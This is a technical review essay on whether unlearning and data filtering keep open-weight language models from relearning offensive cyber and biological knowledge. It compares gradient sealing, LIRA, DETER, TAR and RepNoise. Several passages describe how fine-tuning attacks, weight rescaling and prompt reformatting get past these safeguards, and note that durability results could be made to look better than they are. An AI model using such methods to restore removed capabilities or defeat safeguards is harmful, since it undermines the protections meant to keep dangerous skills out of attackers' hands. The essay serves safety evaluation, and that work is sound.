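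These token counts are not comparable to the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until a model predicted medical text well, while *Deep Ignorance* tested answers to biology questions. The ability to predict text can recover before the ability to answer questions. At the end of the PubMed attack, which ran well past the point of recovery in the table, the largest DETER model was still worse than the document-filtered one at answering medical exam questions. An experimenter who measured only how well a model predicts exploit code might likewise conclude too early that the skill had recovered.

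Another result shows that a model's score before an attack can be misleading. An optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, keeps running statistics on recent updates. When ordinary training and gradient ascent shared these statistics, the smallest model's loss on medical text ended up 10.99 above that of an unfiltered model, compared with 0.47 when each kept its own. The model with shared statistics therefore seemed to have lost far more medical knowledge. But an attacker needed almost the same amount of fine-tuning in both cases, 1.62 and 1.66 times as much as for document filtering. Sharing the statistics also badly damaged the model's knowledge of biology, raising its loss there by 25.60 instead of 0.57.

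### Making a finished model harder to retrain

Filtering and DETER both require control over the original training. Other methods start from a finished model.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to block the signal that fine-tuning uses. During training, the signal that reaches the weights feeding a neuron depends on the slope of the neuron's response. In the common type of neuron they worked with, the slope is 0.5 when the input is zero and about −0.05 when the input is −4. A neuron with a strongly negative input therefore hardly learns. The method, gradient sealing, has three stages:

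1. Fine-tune a throwaway copy of the model on some forbidden text and note which neurons' inputs rise.
2. Discard the copy and return to the original weights.
3. Train the original to push those neurons' inputs far below zero on forbidden text, while also forgetting that text and keeping its other abilities.

The cybersecurity test used Zephyr-7B. The WMDP cyber forget set was split into two halves of 500 documents, one for the defender and one for the attacker. Both halves were offensive text from the same collection, so the attacker trained on the kind of material the model was meant to forget. The table gives WMDP-cyber scores after 125 attack steps.

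| Model | WMDP-cyber score |
|---|---|
| No defence | 43.8% |
| NPO with loss flattening | 35.6% |
| RMU | 32.5% |
| NPO | 31.1% |
| Gradient sealing | 30.2% |

Gradient sealing did best, but it beat plain NPO by less than a point. With 1,987 questions, each score has a margin of error of about two points, and every result comes from a single run.

The attack was also weak. It left plain RMU at 32.5%, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues' attacks raised an RMU model to 42.2% on average. Li, Wang and colleagues used one low learning rate for every model. The table therefore shows how the methods compare under a mild attack, and gives little idea of what a determined attacker could recover.

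Their measurements also suggest that the seal is partial. In a different model, which they protected against learning about invented authors, sealing lowered the sealed neurons' average slope by 23%, and ten passes through the attack data reversed about 70% of that reduction.

Loss flattening, the second row of the table, works on a similar principle. Ordinary unlearning finds weights at which the model fails on the forgotten material, but the model may succeed again at weights very close by. Flattening looks for a point whose whole neighbourhood fails:

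minimise over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the weights, δ is any small change to them, and ρ is the largest change considered. L_forget is low when the model fails on the forgotten material, and λ sets how much other abilities count.

The model with two weights gives the forgotten answer when k × g is at least 1. After unlearning (k = 1.7, g = 0.4), one harmless training step to g = 0.7 restored the answer. If the developer requires the model to fail after any change of size 0.3 or less, unlearning has to continue until k is about 1.3. The same harmless step then gives 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, and the answer stays hidden. But the next step raises g to 0.85 and the product to 1.1, and the answer returns. Flattening delays recovery by one step but doesn't prevent it, because k never reached zero.

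In the cyber test, adding flattening to NPO made the result worse, at 35.6% instead of 31.1%. A possible reason comes from the tests with invented authors, which Li, Wang and colleagues ran on six models. Flattening reduced the amount of text an attacker could extract from all six when the attacker trained on the same questions the defender had used, but it clearly helped in only one when the attacker used other questions about the same authors. The neighbourhood that flattening protects may therefore be specific to the forget set, and a security team's advisories would differ from that set far more than one question about an author differs from another. Moving the weights a long way from the original, as Siddiqui and colleagues did with image classifiers, doesn't require the defender to predict the direction of the attacker's fine-tuning.

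*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) presents LIRA, a method that changes how the model processes a request. LIRA trains a classifier to detect from the model's internal activations whether a prompt asks for forbidden knowledge. It then trains the model's middle layers until the classifier can't tell, retrains the classifier, and repeats. As a result, the layers that produce the answer receive similar activations for a question about an attack and an ordinary question.

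LIRA lowered the WMDP-cyber score of Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open-weight model, from 58% to 37%, with almost no loss on general computing. Easley and Farquhar consider this close to ideal because the benchmark contains harmless questions. They checked a sample of 128 questions and judged 20 harmless, such as one about changing a file's permissions. A model that knows those 20 and guesses on the other 108 would score (20 + 0.25 × 108) / 128, or about 37%. But the match is less impressive than it looks, because they stopped training once accuracy fell below 38%.

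Easley and Farquhar didn't run a fine-tuning attack on the model after it unlearned cyber knowledge, so LIRA has no relearning result. They acknowledge that LIRA doesn't stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model, and that the knowledge may remain in a form the model can't express. LIRA is designed to suppress knowledge rather than remove it, so it suits a company that keeps the weights private.

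### A model that never saw the data can still learn fast

Filtering seems to offer a guarantee that unlearning can't, since a model can't have stored what it never read. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, proved that even this doesn't ensure slow relearning. Their simplest case is a model with one weight, a:

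1. The input x is either −1 or +1, and the right answer is x itself. The model outputs a × x.
2. The developer releases the model with a = 0. It outputs 0 for every input, so its output carries no information about the answer. If the developer never trained a on the harmful data, the weight carries no information about that data either.
3. The attacker takes one training step. The loss is (a − 1)²/2, and its gradient at a = 0 is −1, so a step of size 1 moves a to 1. The model now answers every question correctly.

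The model learns this quickly because the input already contains everything it needs. Similarly, a model that codes very well already has much of what it needs to learn exploitation.

The other part of the argument shows that the same model can come in fast and slow versions. A language model's attention layers decide which earlier words matter for the next one. Two sets of weights in these layers, called queries and keys, affect the output only through their product, so multiplying every query weight by 8 and dividing every key weight by 8 leaves the model's outputs exactly the same.

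Rescaling does affect training, however. Take one query weight and one key weight, both equal to 1. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so a small training step changes their product by 1 unit through each weight, or 2 units in total. After rescaling, the query weight is 8 and the key weight is 1/8. The key weight's gradient is now 8 times as large, and any change in the key weight changes the product by 8 times as much, so the key weight contributes 64 units. The query weight contributes 1/64 of a unit. The same training step therefore changes the product by about 32 times as much as before.

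Rosati and colleagues applied this to two models from *Deep Ignorance*, one with the strict filter and one without any filter. They attacked the models by fine-tuning them on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps, with three random seeds for each version, and tested them on the training questions and on held-out ones.

| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions | Typical steps to reach 60% on training questions |
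|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The rescaling took one pass over the weights and no extra data. It made the filtered model perform as well as the unfiltered one on the training questions. Rescaling in the opposite direction made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one, although nobody had removed anything from it. A developer could publish a model rescaled to learn slowly and report excellent durability, and an attacker could undo the rescaling in minutes.

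Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once the form of the weights is taken into account. The held-out scores don't support a conclusion that strong. They matter more than accuracy on the training questions, which a model can memorise, because they test biology the attack didn't supply. On the held-out questions, rescaling closed 8.7 of the 14.7 points between the filtered and unfiltered models. The remaining 6-point gap is uncertain because scores varied by several points across the three seeds. The comparison also pairs a filtered model rescaled for speed with an unfiltered model in its original form, and rescaling the unfiltered model for speed might widen the gap again. In addition, the attack was far shorter than the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*.

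They claim less for the proof itself, saying it limits what filtering can certify but doesn't show that filtering is useless. A developer therefore can't cite a clean training set as evidence that a model won't learn exploitation later. The developer has to measure how fast the model learns it, and should let the attacker in that test rescale the weights first.

### Safeguards that fail in a slightly different test

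Rosati had earlier helped develop RepNoise, which pushes the model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise. Qi and colleagues re-examined two safeguards, RepNoise and TAR. They mostly used the attacks that each safeguard's developers had claimed it could resist, with small changes.

The original RepNoise test had no randomness because its code presented the fine-tuning data in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran the attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the worst run left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. The attack succeeded more consistently when they replaced the RepNoise team's code with a widely used fine-tuning program.

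An early version of the TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP's biology questions, the same as guessing. Qi and colleagues put the same questions into the underlying model's usual chat format and read the answer from the model's full reply instead of from the probabilities of the four answer letters. The score rose above 45% without any fine-tuning.

The TAR team then released a second version after finding biology text in the retain set, which had been teaching the model to keep some of what it was supposed to forget. The new version no longer failed the chat-format test, but the fix had made it worse at harmless biology, and it often answered questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. Qi and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher for less natural text. The perplexity of answers to harmless biology questions was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first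 TAR version and 16.4 for the second.

Later researchers responded unevenly to the problems with TAR. *Deep Ignorance* left TAR out of its comparisons, citing TAR's cost, its weak resistance to fine-tuning and the damage it does to other abilities. Rathi and Radford tuned the attacker's learning rate for each model, as did Glarou and Jaggi, who also averaged their main results over three fine-tuning seeds but trained each model from scratch only once. Rosati and colleagues added the form of the weights to the list of details that evaluators should report. Gradient sealing appeared after all these problems were public, but the evidence for it still comes from single runs with a fixed attack.

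### Why defensive data is the hard case

None of these experiments resembles the task of a security team that trains a model on its own material:

| Approach | Subject the model should lack | What the attacker trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Biological threats | Text about biological threats; WMDP biology questions |
| Document filtering in protein models | Viral proteins | The removed sequences |
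| Token filtering | Medicine | Medical research |
| DETER | Medicine | Medical research |
| Gradient sealing and loss flattening | Offensive cyber knowledge | The other half of the cyber forget set |
| LIRA | Offensive cyber knowledge | Nothing |
| TAR, as Qi and colleagues tested it | Biological threats | The forget set and, separately, the retain set |

A safeguard can stop an attacker who trains a model on forgotten material by blocking all learning from that material. But a security team wants the model to learn, so a safeguard that keeps it from learning anything about security has failed, even if no offensive skill ever returns.

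A useful test of a safeguard against relearning has to report changes in both defensive skill and attack success. Suppose an unlearned model reviews 60% of patches correctly and completes 20% of a set of attacks. After training on advisories and diffs, it reviews 75% of patches correctly and completes 45% of the attacks. A developer tries two safeguards, repeating the same training with each. With the first, the model reviews 61% of patches correctly and completes 20% of the attacks. With the second, it reaches 73% and 24%. A test that measured only attacks would favor the first safeguard, even though it blocks 14 of the 15 points of improvement in patch review that the team wanted. The second keeps 13 of those points, and attack success rises by 4 points instead of 25.

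Gradient sealing comes closest to having such a test, because Li, Wang and colleagues also checked whether sealed models could still learn harmless text. They fine-tuned three sealed models on economics text, and each ended up predicting it almost as well as its unsealed counterpart. They then attacked one of these models with the forbidden text about invented authors, and it still revealed less of it than an unprotected model did. The economics result is good evidence that sealing doesn't stop all learning. But economics has little in common with the forbidden text, so the two probably rely on different neurons. A sealed security model might well learn economics easily but advisories slowly, because the method selects neurons that respond to attack text, and advisories probably activate many of the same ones.

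Extending the medical experiments could provide a closer analogue with little extra work, since the models and data already exist. Biology relates to medicine somewhat as defensive security relates to attack. Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi, measured how much biology their models kept, but neither group seems to have fine-tuned the models on biology to see how quickly they learned it and whether medical ability returned. A large rise in medical ability after biology training would be a bad sign for defensive fine-tuning, but a small one wouldn't settle the matter, since programming may share more with exploitation than biology does with medicine.

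Filtering can also make it harder to teach a model to distinguish closely related topics. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, and that those trained with token removal were easier to teach to refuse medical questions. But the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease because they had seen too little of either. A developer who filtered all security text could probably teach the model to refuse security questions in general, but might not be able to teach it to refuse attacks while helping with defence. Filtering only offensive text avoids this, but leaves the model more knowledge from which to develop offensive ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, gained most of its exploitation ability without the late security data.

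A filtered model may not need fine-tuning to use dangerous information it hasn't learned. The *Deep Ignorance* models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Security agents routinely read the advisory, the diff and the source code before they start, so a model with no stored knowledge of a flaw can still be given everything published about it. Safeguards in the style of Circuit Breakers helped against this, but no tested defence held up when an attacker combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

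### Hosted models and released weights

A company that fine-tunes models on its own servers and never releases the weights can check each model before the customer uses it:

1. The company fine-tunes the model on the customer's security documents.
2. It runs the result on real exploitation tasks and compares it with the model before fine-tuning.
3. If the score has risen too far, the company unlearns the offensive material again.
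4. It then repeats the attack test and also tests the customer's own task, such as sorting vulnerability reports.

The last unlearning step comes after the last fine-tuning step, so the safeguard only has to withstand prompts, not fine-tuning. This much weaker requirement suits LIRA and also RMU, which was designed mainly for this setting. The company has to enforce the order, though. If a customer can fine-tune the finished model again, the company must repeat the whole process.

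In step 4, a model might pass the attack test but fail at sorting reports, and the company would have to decide which matters more. LIRA's small loss on general computing is encouraging, but Easley and Farquhar didn't measure defensive security knowledge or try the method on a model that had just learned some. Nobody appears to have published a full run of this process with a security customer's data.

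Because ExploitBench includes so few flaws to exploit, a rise from 4 completed attacks to 7 could easily be chance, while a rise from 4 to 13 probably isn't. The company can make up for an imperfect test by monitoring how customers use the model, blocking certain requests and withdrawing the model if something goes wrong.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, and anyone can remove a filter that runs outside the model. The developer's only chance to test is before release, which means guessing what users will train on. Defensive material is easy to predict and collect, so a developer could fine-tune its own model on guides, advisories and patch diffs and report what offensive capability returned.

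Such a test would be most useful to well-meaning users. The methods so far offer little protection against a determined attacker, since reversing the best-studied filter costs less than $100 and public contest write-ups are easy to find. They may still keep users from restoring the capability by accident. Five thousand advisories of 400 tokens each come to 2 million tokens, about as much text as it took to undo DETER in medicine. But that text was medical research, which taught the model exactly what it lacked. If advisories teach offensive skills less directly, a security team's single training run might leave the safeguard mostly intact.
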